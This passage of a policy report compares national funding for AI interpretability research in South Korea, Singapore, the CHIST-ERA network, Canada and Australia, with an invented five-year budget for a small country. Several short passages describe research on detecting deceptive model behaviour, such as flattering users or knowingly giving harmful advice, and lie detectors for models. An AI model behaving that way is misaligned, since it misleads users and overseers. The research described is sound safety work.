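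The purpose of the new centres suits interpretability better than the Digital Trust Centre's grants did. *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (Teo, 2026) calls for them to work on "long-term, difficult questions" and share their findings openly. The plan also supports doctoral fellowships and visiting professorships, which have already brought in eight researchers from abroad to work with local ones. A visiting professor could help a Singapore group enter the field if someone carries on the work after she leaves.

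### One field or a wide mandate

South Korea's narrower mandate has kept a group working on related problems for years. Jiyeon Han, for instance, wrote papers with Choi from 2021 to 2025 on faulty units in image generators, unusual images and the parts of a model that make its output more creative. By contrast, Singapore's one explainability grant could pay for at most three years. The Korean label was also broad enough for researchers to move from ranking inputs to tracing circuits without asking for a new mandate.

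A wide mandate gives the government other benefits for its money. Singapore has people who can test an AI agent this year and something else the next, and they won't all become redundant if one research method fails. But urgent work tends to take priority over slow work. An institute that owes its foreign partners a joint test will find it hard to spare its best engineer for two years of research on circuits.

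Both centres depend heavily on particular people. Choi led the first Korean project, directs the centre and runs INEEJI, and his slides are the fullest account of the results. If he left for INEEJI, the ministry would need someone to take over the whole programme. In Singapore, Lam Kwok Yan is the Digital Trust Centre's executive director and has supervised some of its doctoral students, but IMDA's role would give the institute some continuity if he left.

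Singapore has spread its grants well beyond the host university. NTU won five of the 17 projects, the government research agency A*STAR six, NUS four and Singapore Management University two. This leaves expertise in several places if the government moves the centre. NTU's position is still awkward because its centre ran the competitions. An outside panel would be a sensible precaution if there isn't one already. The 2026 plan should reduce dependence on one host by creating several centres.

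### Papers, patents and people

Choi counts 87 papers at leading AI conferences, 45 in leading journals, 44 open-source projects and 37 patents from the first Korean project. Only two of the patents had been registered. A later list has 106 conference papers and 54 journal papers, but he doesn't make clear whether it includes the earlier ones. In 2020 a Korean researcher proposed an international technical specification on explainability, which Choi calls the first of its kind.

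The centre also built foreign connections early. It invited Gunning, the manager of DARPA's programme, to speak at a symposium in Seoul (KAIST XAI Center, 2018), and he and Choi published an article together the following year. All this is good evidence of an active research group, but weaker evidence of expertise that would outlast the group, because Choi's slides give the number of online tutorials but not the number of doctorates or where former students work.

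Singapore set a target of training 100 "R&D talents" in digital trust. It hasn't published how many it has trained, or made clear whether an engineer who spends a year at the Digital Trust Centre counts the same as someone with a doctorate. The centre publishes accounts by three scholarship holders who started in 2022. One has recently finished, and another hopes for an academic career. None of them mentions interpretability, and the one who describes her research topic most clearly works on privacy.

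## How countries pool research money across borders

South Korea and Singapore each had enough money for a national centre. In 2019, Estonia set aside €100,000 for a European competition on explainable AI and environmental computing, enough for one small project. That sum would hardly justify recruiting an international panel of reviewers. A country in this position can join a competition in which each country pays only its own researchers, as in the European network CHIST-ERA, or pay into a fund that another country runs, as Canada and Australia did with Britain's Alignment Project.

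### CHIST-ERA's call on explainable machine learning

CHIST-ERA is an EU-supported network of public research funders, most of them European. Every year it chooses two new subjects in computing and invites joint projects on them. For 2019 it chose explainable machine learning and computing for environmental sustainability. It then held a workshop in Tallinn where researchers identified the main challenges in both.

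CHIST-ERA's *Call 2019 for Research Proposals* (2019) lists 28 funding organisations from 25 countries and regions: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Québec, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Together they offered about €16 million for the call's two subjects, with no fixed share for explainable AI.

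A project needed partners requesting funding in at least three of these places, and normally had three to six partners. Researchers in one country could request at most 60% of a project's funding, and a single partner at most 40%. Projects lasted two or three years.

One panel of experts ranked all the proposals on explainable AI. Its chair came from the University of Washington and its deputy chair from an Austrian AI institute, according to *Comité d'évaluation scientifique* (2020), a list from the French research agency ANR. The members included a scientist from Apple. The national agencies shared the competition but kept their funds separate, and after the ranking each agency signed a grant agreement with its own researchers.

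*CHIST-ERA Call 2019*, a page in ERA-LEARN's database of European research partnerships, lists 162 short proposals, 79 full proposals and 18 funded projects. The Polish National Science Centre (NCN, 2020) counted 17 funded projects. By either count, about 11% of the short proposals led to funding, compared with an average of 18% that CHIST-ERA had reported for its earlier calls.

At least 11 of the winning projects were on explainable AI. ANR's *CHIST-ERA Call 2019* (2021) names eight with French partners, on subjects such as face recognition, false information and machine maintenance. One of them, INFORM, has interpretability in its full title and studies neural networks that take measurements from medical images. Another winner, MUCCA, tested existing explanation methods on problems in particle physics, medicine and neuroscience to find where they fail.

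Partners in the same project could face different national rules. Israel funded only projects that included a company, while Estonia, Sweden and Britain didn't fund companies at all. The Czech agency covered at most 70% of the Czech partners' costs and required a usable result, such as a patent, a prototype or software. The Flemish agency funded basic research, so Czech and Flemish teams with a joint proposal could owe their funders different kinds of results.

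### When one agency runs out of money

A joint project needs money from several agencies, so it can fail to get funded if one of them runs out. Suppose the panel's top-ranked project has teams in Estonia, France and Poland, and the runner-up has teams in Estonia, Switzerland and Spain. Each Estonian team asks for €100,000, which is the Estonian agency's whole budget, so the agency funds only the team in the top-ranked project. The Swiss and Spanish agencies still have money for the runner-up, but they can't pay an Estonian team. Their money goes to a lower-ranked project with teams in Latvia, Switzerland and Spain.

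The Estonian team could stay in the runner-up project if it found money elsewhere, but CHIST-ERA didn't count self-funded partners towards the minimum of three countries. With only Swiss and Spanish funding requests left, the project would no longer qualify. An extra partner in a fourth country would have kept it eligible. CHIST-ERA could ask a team to apply to a different agency in its country, but only Austria, Belgium and Italy had more than one agency in this call. Otherwise, the Estonian agency would have to find another €100,000.

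The French, Polish and Portuguese agencies and one of the projects have published which countries were involved in 14 of the winners, so the budgets can be checked against the results. The figures in the last column of this table are minimums because three or four winners are missing.

| Country | Budget for the call | Limit per project | Projects expected | Projects among the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
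| Estonia | €100,000 | €100,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Ireland | €150,000 | None stated | 1 | 2 |
| Portugal | €300,000 | €100,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Luxembourg | €350,000 | €350,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Poland | €500,000 | None | 2 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | €1 million | €350,000 | 3 | 5 |
| Turkey | €1 million | €150,000 | 6 | 1 |
| France | €2 million | €350,000 | 8–10 | 9 |

Five of these countries took part in more projects than their agencies had planned for. Portugal's agency, FCT, had pledged €300,000, but its *International Cooperation* lists awards totalling €535,265, which is 78% more. If FCT had kept to its pledge, about three of the six projects would have lost their Portuguese partner or collapsed. The other agencies may also have added money, or they may have made smaller awards.

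Turkey's agency, by contrast, offered ten times as much as Estonia's but appears in only one of the 14 projects, and it couldn't use the leftover money to pay for an Estonian team. Hungary, Israel, Lithuania, Québec and Slovakia don't appear in any of them. Their agencies kept whatever they didn't award, so a country risks little money by joining.

The list of winners doesn't show how many better projects failed because one national agency had run out of money. When proposals tied, CHIST-ERA's rules took this problem into account by favouring projects from countries with fewer requests for money. Otherwise, the budgets gave applicants a reason to choose partners partly by how much money the partners' national agencies had. A professor in Paris who needed a partner from a third country would have been safer choosing a colleague in Istanbul than one in Tartu, even if the one in Tartu knew more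 about the subject.

### Four universities and a nutrition coach

Luxembourg's only project among the 14 was EXPECTATION. Short proposals were due in February 2020, and the project began in April 2021. HES-SO, a Swiss university of applied sciences, coordinated it, and its partners were the universities of Bologna and Luxembourg and Özyeğin University in Istanbul. They set out to build a chatbot that recommends recipes, explains its recommendations and adapts both to the user.

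Luxembourg's agency had planned to give one project up to €350,000. Judging by the spending figures in the project's reports, it gave between €275,000 and €350,000, three to four times what Portugal gave each of its teams. The money apparently secured this small country a substantial role. Its researchers helped design the conversation between user and chatbot, studied the legal and ethical limits of such a system, and worked on ways to evaluate its explanations.

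The project's work on the inside of models came mainly from Switzerland and Bologna. EXPECTATION's *CHIST-ERA Project Periodic Report* (2023) describes a Swiss method, DEXiRE, that turns a trained neural network into a list of rules:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record whether each neuron inside it is "on" or "off".
2. Find the patterns of on and off that occur most often with each answer, and the neurons that matter most to it.
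3. Write these patterns as logical rules and remove the unnecessary ones.
4. Replace the neurons in the rules with the original inputs.

The result might be a rule such as "if the dish has over 20 grams of protein and little sugar, recommend it" (an invented example). The researchers also applied the method to a network that diagnoses head and neck cancer. They describe checking the final rules against the correct answers for the training examples. This shows whether the rules are accurate on familiar cases, but a rule can be accurate without matching what the network does. As with the Norwegian ship project's trees, someone would also have to compare the rules with the network's own answers, preferably on new cases.

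Some of the chatbot's explanations were much simpler. If a recipe scored well for its protein, a program picked a ready-made sentence about protein and added a random introduction. This is honest as long as protein was one of the criteria. But the researchers wanted these sentences to be "alluring", so they are partly advertisements for the recipe.

The Istanbul team tested one version on 53 people in Turkey, who compared it with a plain recommendation system. Some found the explanations boring to read, so the team redesigned the display and ran another study with 54 people. The team called the outcome promising, but the report gives no figures. To evaluate explanations, the partners adapted questions by Hoffman, Mueller and two colleagues. Mueller had worked on the measures for DARPA's explainable AI programme, so some of that programme's work had reached Europe. The partners changed the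 focus of the questions from whether an explanation helps users understand how the software works to whether it helps them choose a recipe. They measure overall performance by whether users like the recipe. A coach could do well on both measures without making users' diets healthier. The partners planned to study changes in eating habits separately, through repeated reports from users. Their main trial, with people from several countries and continents, was not due to begin until August 2023.

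### Four paymasters

The partners in EXPECTATION, a CHIST-ERA project, planned their work together but depended on four national agencies for the money. A year after the start, Bologna had received nothing from Italy, according to the project's *CHIST-ERA Project Periodic Report* (2022). Its lead researcher used other university funds, which a university without spare money could not have provided, and one technical report arrived four months late. The next periodic report repeats the complaint about funding word for word, so the complaint may have been out of date by then. After two years, Bologna had spent €123,493, almost its whole budget.

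The Turkish team's budget was in lira, which was losing value. Judging by its spending figures, the whole budget was worth about €45,000 at the first report and about €25,000 at the second. The team had trouble buying equipment from the rest of Europe and worried about the cost of travelling to Switzerland. It had put in more than 45 months of work for €12,595, while the Swiss team had put in 33 months for €246,000. Lower wages can't explain all of that difference. Students whom the grant paid little or nothing probably did much of the Turkish work.

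Amro Najjar, who had done most of the University of Luxembourg's work on the project, left during the first year for a permanent post at LIST, another research institute in the country. The partners wanted him to stay on the project, so after discussions with the national agency, the university agreed to transfer part of its budget to LIST. It also hired a postdoctoral researcher, Igor Tchappi. Luxembourg therefore kept its main expert and gained another, though nobody can know whether Najjar would have got the post without the project. If he had moved to Germany, which wasn't part of the funding call, the university could not simply have transferred the money to his new employer.

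The partners published 11 papers in the first year, five of which had authors from teams in more than one country. After two years, their publication list had 38 entries, including one duplicate and a paper on road traffic with no obvious link to the project. Bologna's two free software libraries are probably the most useful results for other researchers. One extracts rules from models, and the other adds rules to them. Bologna also scheduled lectures on these methods in two master's programmes, and the lectures can continue after the grant ends.

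### Canada's million dollars

In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that its AI Safety Institute would contribute C$1 million to the Alignment Project through CIFAR. That is roughly £540,000, or 2% of the fund's eventual £27 million. Canadian researchers won four of the 60 grants, or about 7%.

The money came back to Canada because CIFAR pays the Canadian winners itself. Brooks reports that each project gets $165,000 for one year, along with computing and expert advice, and may get a second year. The four projects cost $660,000 in the first year. The remaining $340,000 could extend two of them, if CIFAR doesn't need it for anything else. Canada would have to add $320,000 to extend all four.

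One of the four teams is looking for guarantees about how several AI agents behave when they work together. Another is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that has begun to misbehave, and a third wants to estimate the risk of failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. None of the four projects is described as interpretability research.

Yonatan Kahn's project at the University of Toronto is the closest to interpretability. He will train models on simulated particle physics data, where he knows the quantities that generated every example, so he can check whether a model has learned those quantities or only a shortcut to the right answer. Korznikov and colleagues used the same idea when they tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data. If Kahn shares his data, interpretability researchers could test their methods on it.

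Canadian officials have said more about their hopes for the fund than about what they have learned from it. When CIFAR announced the winners, before they had produced any results, AI minister Evan Solomon spoke of economic resilience and Canada's leadership in responsible AI. The most informative decision is CIFAR's administrative choice to count the four projects as part of its own research programme for the institute, which makes Canada's contribution much closer to CHIST-ERA than to a gift.

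### Australia's late arrival

The UK AI Security Institute lists Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's industry department, among the fund's backers. Neither government appears to have published the size of Australia's contribution or named an Australian grant recipient.

Australia joined in February 2026, five months after applications had closed. Australian researchers had already been able to apply because the competition was open to every country, so the contribution didn't affect their eligibility, but it may have helped pay for additional winners. Contributing at that stage would normally give a country some say in the next round, but the British institute has said that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. Unless Australia made an arrangement like Canada's, it has probably paid mostly for research in other countries. That can still be a good use of money, since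 Australians benefit from safer AI wherever it is developed, but it trains few Australians.

### Canada's grants at home

Canada also funds AI safety research separately from Britain. The federal industry department funds a programme at CIFAR, which CIFAR describes as the independent research arm of the government's AI Safety Institute. Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* that the programme opened in June 2025 with ten one-year "Catalyst" grants of $100,000 each. Each grant can support up to two postdoctoral researchers, though the $100,000 would have to cover both of them and all the project's other costs.

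CIFAR's ten one-year domestic grants cost $1 million, the same as Canada's contribution to Britain's Alignment Project. That contribution will pay for about six project-years, each with 65% more money than a domestic grant and with access to computing and British advisers. The British fund would suit an experiment on a large model better, while the domestic grants let CIFAR try more ideas and support more people.

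By February 2026 the programme had sixteen projects, including the four in the British fund. In March, CIFAR awarded over $1 million more for problems that are partly social, such as false information. One of these projects includes researchers from Cornell University and the interpretability company Goodfire, but its subject is public knowledge of AI, not how models work internally. Interpretability researchers can apply to the programme, but they compete with all other AI safety researchers, as they do in Singapore.

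The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, a public record of federal spending, lists developing and retaining highly qualified people among the programme's expected results. One-year grants like those in AI Forge are poorly suited to this, though they can keep a postdoctoral researcher in Canada for a while.

### What a country gains and gives up

A small country may benefit more from shared reviewers than from the money. If only five people there understand interpretability, they will probably be the applicants, and nobody at home can judge them impartially. A foreign panel solves this problem but is less able to judge whether the country needs the work. That may be why CHIST-ERA's panel scored scientific quality and wider impact but left eligibility and budgets to the national agencies.

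Pooling also gets small teams into bigger projects. Portugal paid €356,659 towards four explainable AI projects with a combined budget of €3.4 million. Its researchers could use the data, software and contacts of all four for about a tenth of the cost. But each Portuguese team had only about €90,000, or €30,000 a year in a three-year project, so most of the work and new expertise were elsewhere.

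Countries that pool their money have little control over which subjects are funded. CHIST-ERA chooses two new subjects every year, and its earlier calls covered quantum computing, consciousness and robots that handle objects. An agency can stay out of a subject it doesn't want, as Sweden and Britain did with environmental computing, but it can't keep explainable AI on the list by itself. In the Alignment Project, the British institute wrote the research questions, though Canada could choose among the applicants. The project would have been a poor fit for work that matters mainly to one country, such as InDeep's test of Dutch grammar.

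A national agency keeps more control over training because it sets the terms for its own researchers. In the CHIST-ERA call, for example, French-speaking Belgium's agency normally gave three-year grants but allowed a fourth year for teams that hired a doctoral student.

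## What a country with few AI researchers needs to start

Small countries can pay into a foreign fund and read most interpretability papers for free. Reading the papers is seldom enough, because these countries also need people at home who can tell which papers matter and whether a company has applied them properly.

### Absorptive capacity

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much better than students who started with LISP. Brief exposure to the earlier knowledge isn't enough, because people build the skill by practising on many related problems.

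On this view, research produces both findings and people who can use other researchers' findings. The harder outside knowledge is to absorb, the more research a firm must do itself. If anyone could use that knowledge without training, the firm's own research would not improve its ability to absorb it.

A single expert isn't enough. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues, but the colleagues must know enough to understand the explanation. When a field is changing quickly and nobody knows where new information will be useful, a firm does better to expose a fairly wide range of staff to it.

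A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, an effect Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". Without experts, the firm misses signs that the field has become important. If it notices them later, catching up costs more because it has less knowledge to build on.

The theory is about companies, so applying it to a government is an analogy. Like a company, a regulator has to judge and use information that other people produce, though it doesn't develop products.

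### A developer's claim

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its lie detector catches 99% of a model's lies and wrongly flags 1% of the model's honest answers. An official who knows some statistics would ask how often the model lies. If it lies in 100 of every 100,000 answers, the detector will catch 99 lies and flag 999 honest answers, so only about 9% of the answers it flags will be lies.

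She can do that calculation without knowing anything about interpretability, but her next questions require knowledge of the field. She should ask whether the developer tested the detector on unfamiliar kinds of conversation, whether the detector tracks the truth or the user's beliefs, and whether the developer has trained the model against it.

A careful reader could collect these questions from published papers. Judging the answers is harder, because they will concern a model that no paper describes. Someone who has trained a few detectors and watched them fail will recognise an evasive answer sooner. The regulator could also ask a local university group to build the same kind of detector for an open-weight model and try to break it. Breaking it would help the regulator decide how much evidence to demand, though it wouldn't prove that the developer's version fails.

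### Supervisors, students and engineers

Supervisors are probably the hardest people to find. EPSRC's *Fundamental AI Research Lab (Grant)*, the terms for a new British AI lab, requires at least six full-time research staff to support ten doctoral students. The lab also needs supervisors, whose time the university can't charge to the grant. At the same ratio, four students would need 2.4 full-time researchers as well as a supervisor.

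A country with no interpretability professor can recruit one from abroad or help a professor in a related subject move into the field. Statistics, linguistics and neuroscience are good starting points, since Cohen and Levinthal expect people to learn best when new material is close to what they know. Sabatti came to explanation methods with statistical tools, and InDeep's researchers worked on language and speech. A foreign colleague can co-supervise the first students.

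In November 2026, Britain's research funding agency, UKRI (2026), announced 20 Turing AI Fellows, with more than £39 million of government money. Three hold fellowships meant to attract AI researchers to Britain, and 17 hold fellowships for experts in other disciplines who want to use AI. One fellow, an Oxford physicist, will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for finding extremely rare events.

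Doctoral places need several years of funding. EPSRC funds students in its new labs for four years and allows at most half of them to come from abroad. A small country may have too few qualified applicants of its own to set such a limit, and foreign students can become permanent residents. It would be sensible to admit two students in the first year and two in the second, so that the first pair can help train the others.

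Groups also need a permanent research engineer, a post that a university may be tempted to leave out. A student can run a small model alone, but an engineer is needed to spread a large model over several GPUs and to keep the group's software working after the student who wrote it graduates.

### Research on one or two GPUs

Four researchers at Charles University in Prague extended a finding from Anthropic's closed models to open-weight ones. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can detect that someone has tampered with its internal activity. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, whose weights take up 64 gigabytes and fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

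The researchers first found the pattern of activity for a concept, such as love, by comparing prompts that asked the model to talk about it with prompts that asked it to talk about anything. They added this pattern to the model's middle layers while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The written conversation was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the model's internal activity.

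At first the model nearly always answered no. The probability of a "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. After the researchers gave it a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without one. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

The group could also read the activity in the model's later layers, where the signal for "yes" became very strong after an injection, then faded just before the output. A regulator who tested only the model's answers could have missed this ability.

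The result doesn't show that the model is aware of itself, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't claim it does. The result also varied between models. With the same document, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model output "yes" 97% of the time when nothing had been injected.

The whole project used about 600 GPU-hours, only a fifth of them for the final experiments. All 600 hours would cost $1,644 at the $2.74 an hour that customers were paying for an H100 GPU in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A group that budgets only for its final experiments will run out of money.

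Small groups can also trace circuits. Franco, Rohr and colleagues, all at Boston University, developed a method that needs one pass through the model (*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, 2026). Unlike Anthropic's team, they don't have to train a replacement model.

Their method explains "attention", the process by which a language model draws on earlier words. For each pair of words, one of the model's attention heads calculates a score:

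score = xᵀΩy

Here x and y are lists of numbers that describe the model's activity at the two words, and Ω is a grid of numbers fixed by training. Since x is the sum of what earlier components contributed, x = o₁ + o₂ + …, the score also splits into one part for each component:

score = o₁ᵀΩy + o₂ᵀΩy + …

Franco and colleagues remove components' contributions to a word's attention score until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold, then repeat the process on the components they have found. Suppose three components contribute 4, 1 and 0.2 to a word's score, for a total of 5.2, and a competing word scores 2. The model turns the scores into shares of attention, and the first word gets e^5.2 / (e^5.2 + e^2), or 96%. Without the first component, its score would be 1.2 and its share 31%, if the competitor's score stayed the same. With a threshold of 50%, the first component alone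 explains why the head attended to that word. The full method also divides each contribution into separate signals.

Researchers traced how Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, arrived at "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In another experiment, which would interest a country with its own language, they gave a model the same grammatical task in four languages. The model reused many components across the languages, but the signals between those components often differed.

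The method is less informative on Gemma 2, the largest of the three models tested. Short descriptions passed a statistical test for 31% of the signals in Gemma 2, compared with 63% in GPT-2 Small. A small group could usefully test whether this decline continues in larger models.

Two other papers give an idea of the hardware this work needs. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines models that reason without writing out the steps. These models are small enough that a typical one trained within a few hours on a single A100, an older GPU. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used one A100 per run on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its researchers wanted to include another existing method, but it was too demanding to use on their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, even with 80 gigabytes of memory.

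Even the largest models are affordable for short periods. Renting the eleven GPUs that the largest Llama 3.1 model needs would cost about $30 an hour at the October price, or $3,000 for a hundred hours. At these prices, a new group's main difficulty is setting up the experiment, so it needs an engineer. The National Deep Inference Fabric would do much of this setup, but a group outside the US generally needs a US collaborator to use its computers.

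### What researchers can't learn from a closed model

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists the conclusions that researchers can draw from each type of model. A closed model is enough to prove that a behaviour exists, but not to do mechanistic interpretability. An open-weight model is sometimes enough, but some questions also require the training data or code.

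A regulator without special access to a model can still disprove some of the developer's claims about it. If the developer claims that the model never gives instructions for making a certain poison, one example of it doing so refutes the claim. But the regulator can't use the model's answers to check a claim that the model refuses because it recognises the danger.

Even tests of behaviour are unreliable on closed models. Companies change their products, sometimes without notice. The scores of two OpenAI models on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. The products also add hidden instructions and filters to the language model, so an outsider who gets a safe answer can't tell whether the model produced it or a filter replaced something worse.

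A regulator could ask AI companies for a fixed version of a model, continued access to old versions, and the option to turn off the filters. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that guarantees the first two. A country of five million people has little power to insist, so it would do better to ask jointly with other countries. Open-weight models also change or disappear from websites, so a university should keep its own copies where the licence allows.

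### A five-year budget for an invented country

This example budget is for a country of five million people and covers one professor, two postdocs, four doctoral students and one engineer. The salaries are assumed, and they include the employer's taxes and pension contributions. Pay varies so much between countries that a ministry would have to replace these figures with its own university's pay scale.

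This estimate of what a doctorate costs uses British figures. EPSRC offered up to £1.9 million for at least ten four-year studentships, or at most £190,000 each. *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, a government announcement from June 2026, lists £2 million for each of two labs, again for at least ten students. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, £190,000 is about $255,000.

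The computing line covers 6,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for ten projects like the one in Prague. It assumes a high price of $4.50 an hour, which the cloud company Nebius has charged for an H100 since 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. EconoTimes gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour.

| Item | Calculation | Five-year cost |
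|---|---|---|
| Professor | 5 years × $160,000 | $800,000 |
| Two postdocs | 2 × 5 years × $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Research engineer | 5 years × $120,000 | $600,000 |
| Four doctoral students | 4 × £190,000 | $1,018,000 |
| Rented GPUs | 30,000 hours × $4.50 | $135,000 |
| Local computers and storage | Assumed | $60,000 |
| Travel, visitors and courses | 5 years × $40,000 | $200,000 |
| University overheads | 25% of everything except the students | $699,000 |
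| **Total** | | **$4,512,000** |

The total is about $900,000 a year, or 18 cents per person. That is below the $1.5 million limit for a one-year AI Forge project and less than a third of the annual cost of South Korea's first national centre.

Rented GPUs account for only 3% of the total. Their price is hard to predict, since H100 rents rose by 35% in 2026, according to an investment firm's figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. If rents rose by 35% every year from the starting price of $4.50, the GPU cost would roughly double to $269,000, and the whole budget would grow by less than 4%.

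Salaries matter much more. If the professor, postdocs and engineer cost 50% more than assumed, the total would rise to about $6 million. The price of a doctorate is also uncertain. At Stanford's $90,000 a year, the four students would cost $1.44 million. But the British price may be too high. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab* (2026), its lab plans to recruit 18 doctoral students in its first phase. If the £2 million covered all of them, each would cost £111,000, although some may be funded from other sources.

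A country can afford to study AI models even if it can't afford to train competitive ones. The British labs aim to invent new kinds of AI, which takes far more computing. EPSRC originally offered them 2 million GPU-hours a year, more than 300 times the allowance here. At October's price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, renting that much would cost about $5.5 million a year, more than the hypothetical country's five-year budget.

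The budget pays for a university group, so the regulator will benefit only if the two work together. The engineer could spend one day a week at the regulator, and each student a few months. Cohen and Levinthal quote a similar argument, that Bell Labs should stay inside the telephone company AT&T because its researchers had to understand the company's problems as well as the science.

### Keeping the people it trains

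If each of the four students has an even chance of staying in the country after graduating, and they decide independently, there is a 69% chance that at least two will stay. To raise that above 90%, the country would have to train seven. In practice their decisions won't be independent, since several may leave together if the professor does. Ulsan lost its explainable AI centre when Choi moved to Daejeon.

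There is little public evidence on what keeps researchers in a country. InDeep, Choi's centre and the explainable AI group in Trondheim have not published where their former students work. UKRI announced its new fellows without reporting whether earlier ones stayed in Britain. The comparison below is therefore based mostly on incentives and arithmetic.

Fellowships can attract someone a university could not otherwise afford. Britain's 20 new fellowships cost an average of about £1.95 million ($2.6 million) each, more than half the invented country's budget. Fellows also have to look for another job when the money runs out. A permanent post on an ordinary salary would probably do more for the professor and engineer than a fellowship.

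A joint post lets a company pay part of a researcher's salary. EPSRC encourages this in its new labs and suggests that partners could endow professorships, add to academics' salaries or host academics at company sites. Joint posts are riskier in a small country, because if the only interpretability professor works one day a week for an AI developer, the regulator has nobody independent to ask about that developer. A bank or shipping company that uses AI would be a safer partner, and a joint post would be less of a problem for a postdoc than for the professor.

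Return grants pay researchers who trained abroad to come home. Two years of a postdoc's salary in this budget cost $200,000, compared with $255,000 for a doctorate. If half the recipients would have returned anyway, each additional researcher costs $400,000, which is still less than the $510,000 it costs to train two students and keep one. The returning researcher has also already learned from an experienced group. The grant should lead to a job, or she may leave again when it ends.

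Remote work costs the state almost nothing. A graduate who works from home for a company abroad pays local taxes and might teach a course. She probably can't discuss her employer's models with the regulator, though, and may have little time for students. This arrangement is better for the country than having her emigrate, but a ministry shouldn't count her as part of the country's public expertise.

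Funders could improve this evidence cheaply by asking former students and fellows once a year where they live and what they do. One person could survey four students by email.

### Money and training from abroad

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, one of the Alignment Project's backers, invited interpretability researchers at universities, research institutes and non-profits anywhere in the world to apply for grants of $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years. It also offered computing, help from software engineers, credits for frontier companies' models, and workshops with other researchers. The engineers and workshops may be as useful to a new group as the money.

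Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* call was narrower than its title suggests, covering deceptive behaviour such as a model flattering users or knowingly giving them harmful advice. Applicants had to detect or correct such behaviour, preferably with tools that outperformed methods that don't use the model's weights. The call excluded work on sparse autoencoders unless it tested their value for this purpose. It also excluded general methods for auditing AI, which a regulator might have wanted most.

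The programme also plans a competition in which "blue teams" use interpretability tools to look for deceptive behaviour they haven't been told about. A small group could learn a lot by testing its methods this way.

A grant of $1 million over three years would cover 37% of the invented group's annual costs, but Schmidt Sciences caps overheads at 10%. If that means 10% of direct costs, a project with $800,000 of direct costs could claim at most $80,000 for overheads. The invented university charges $200,000 for them, so it would then have to find the other $120,000. The reviewers also judge whether the team has the right expertise, so a country probably needs its own money to build a group that can win this kind of grant.

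The call closed on 26 May, according to *Open call* (2026), a notice from the University of California, Santa Cruz to its scientists. Schmidt Sciences describes it as a pilot that could lead to much larger funding if it goes well. Schmidt Sciences' wider programme, Science of Trustworthy AI, offered up to $5 million per project and also closed in May. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint call from the Cooperative AI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, offered applicants worldwide up to $1 million for research on how AI systems interact, with a deadline in August.

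Training abroad can cover topics that one professor can't. MATS, based in Berkeley, California, pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. ARENA, a course in London, publishes its exercises online, so a university could use them without sending anyone abroad.

Programmes like MATS also introduce a country's best students to foreign employers, and some students will not come back. Forbidding them to go would be a mistake, since they could leave after graduating anyway and would learn less by staying. To encourage them to return, a university can send them in the middle of their doctorates, when they still have a thesis to finish at home, and offer them a postdoc before they start looking for jobs. It can also use its travel budget to bring over a mentor for a month, who could train several people at once.

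### Buying expertise or specialising elsewhere

A finance minister might reasonably object that a country of five million can't have experts in everything. It buys aircraft without designing them, and it could hire consultants to examine AI models and rely on the findings that Britain's AI Security Institute publishes for free.

Cohen and Levinthal accept that a firm can buy some expertise, but think this works less well when the knowledge has to fit closely with the firm's other activities. A consultant can test a lie detector, but someone in the government still has to decide what to test, notice if the consultant has chosen an easy method, and apply the result to local law. The field is also small, so a good consultant may have worked for the developer or hope to work there.

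The objection is still a good argument against the full budget. A regulator could hire two specialists for about $240,000 a year and pay outsiders for larger tests. If the specialists spent one day a week repeating published experiments, they would keep up some of the practice that Cohen and Levinthal consider essential. This plan costs about a quarter as much as the university group. But it trains no successors, and losing one person would halve the team.

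The suggestion that the country should specialise in something else is harder to answer. The argument from absorptive capacity applies equally to vaccines or cryptography, so a government can't use it to choose a subject. Cohen and Levinthal add that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to judge how much more would be worth having. That may be true, but experts in any subject could make the same case for funding.

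A country that starts late also runs less risk of being locked out than it would in some industries, because interpretability researchers publish most of their tools, and methods go out of fashion quickly. A country that had waited until 2026 would have avoided spending several years on sparse autoencoders, but it would have had nobody who could explain why DeepMind gave them lower priority or assess a company that still relied on them.

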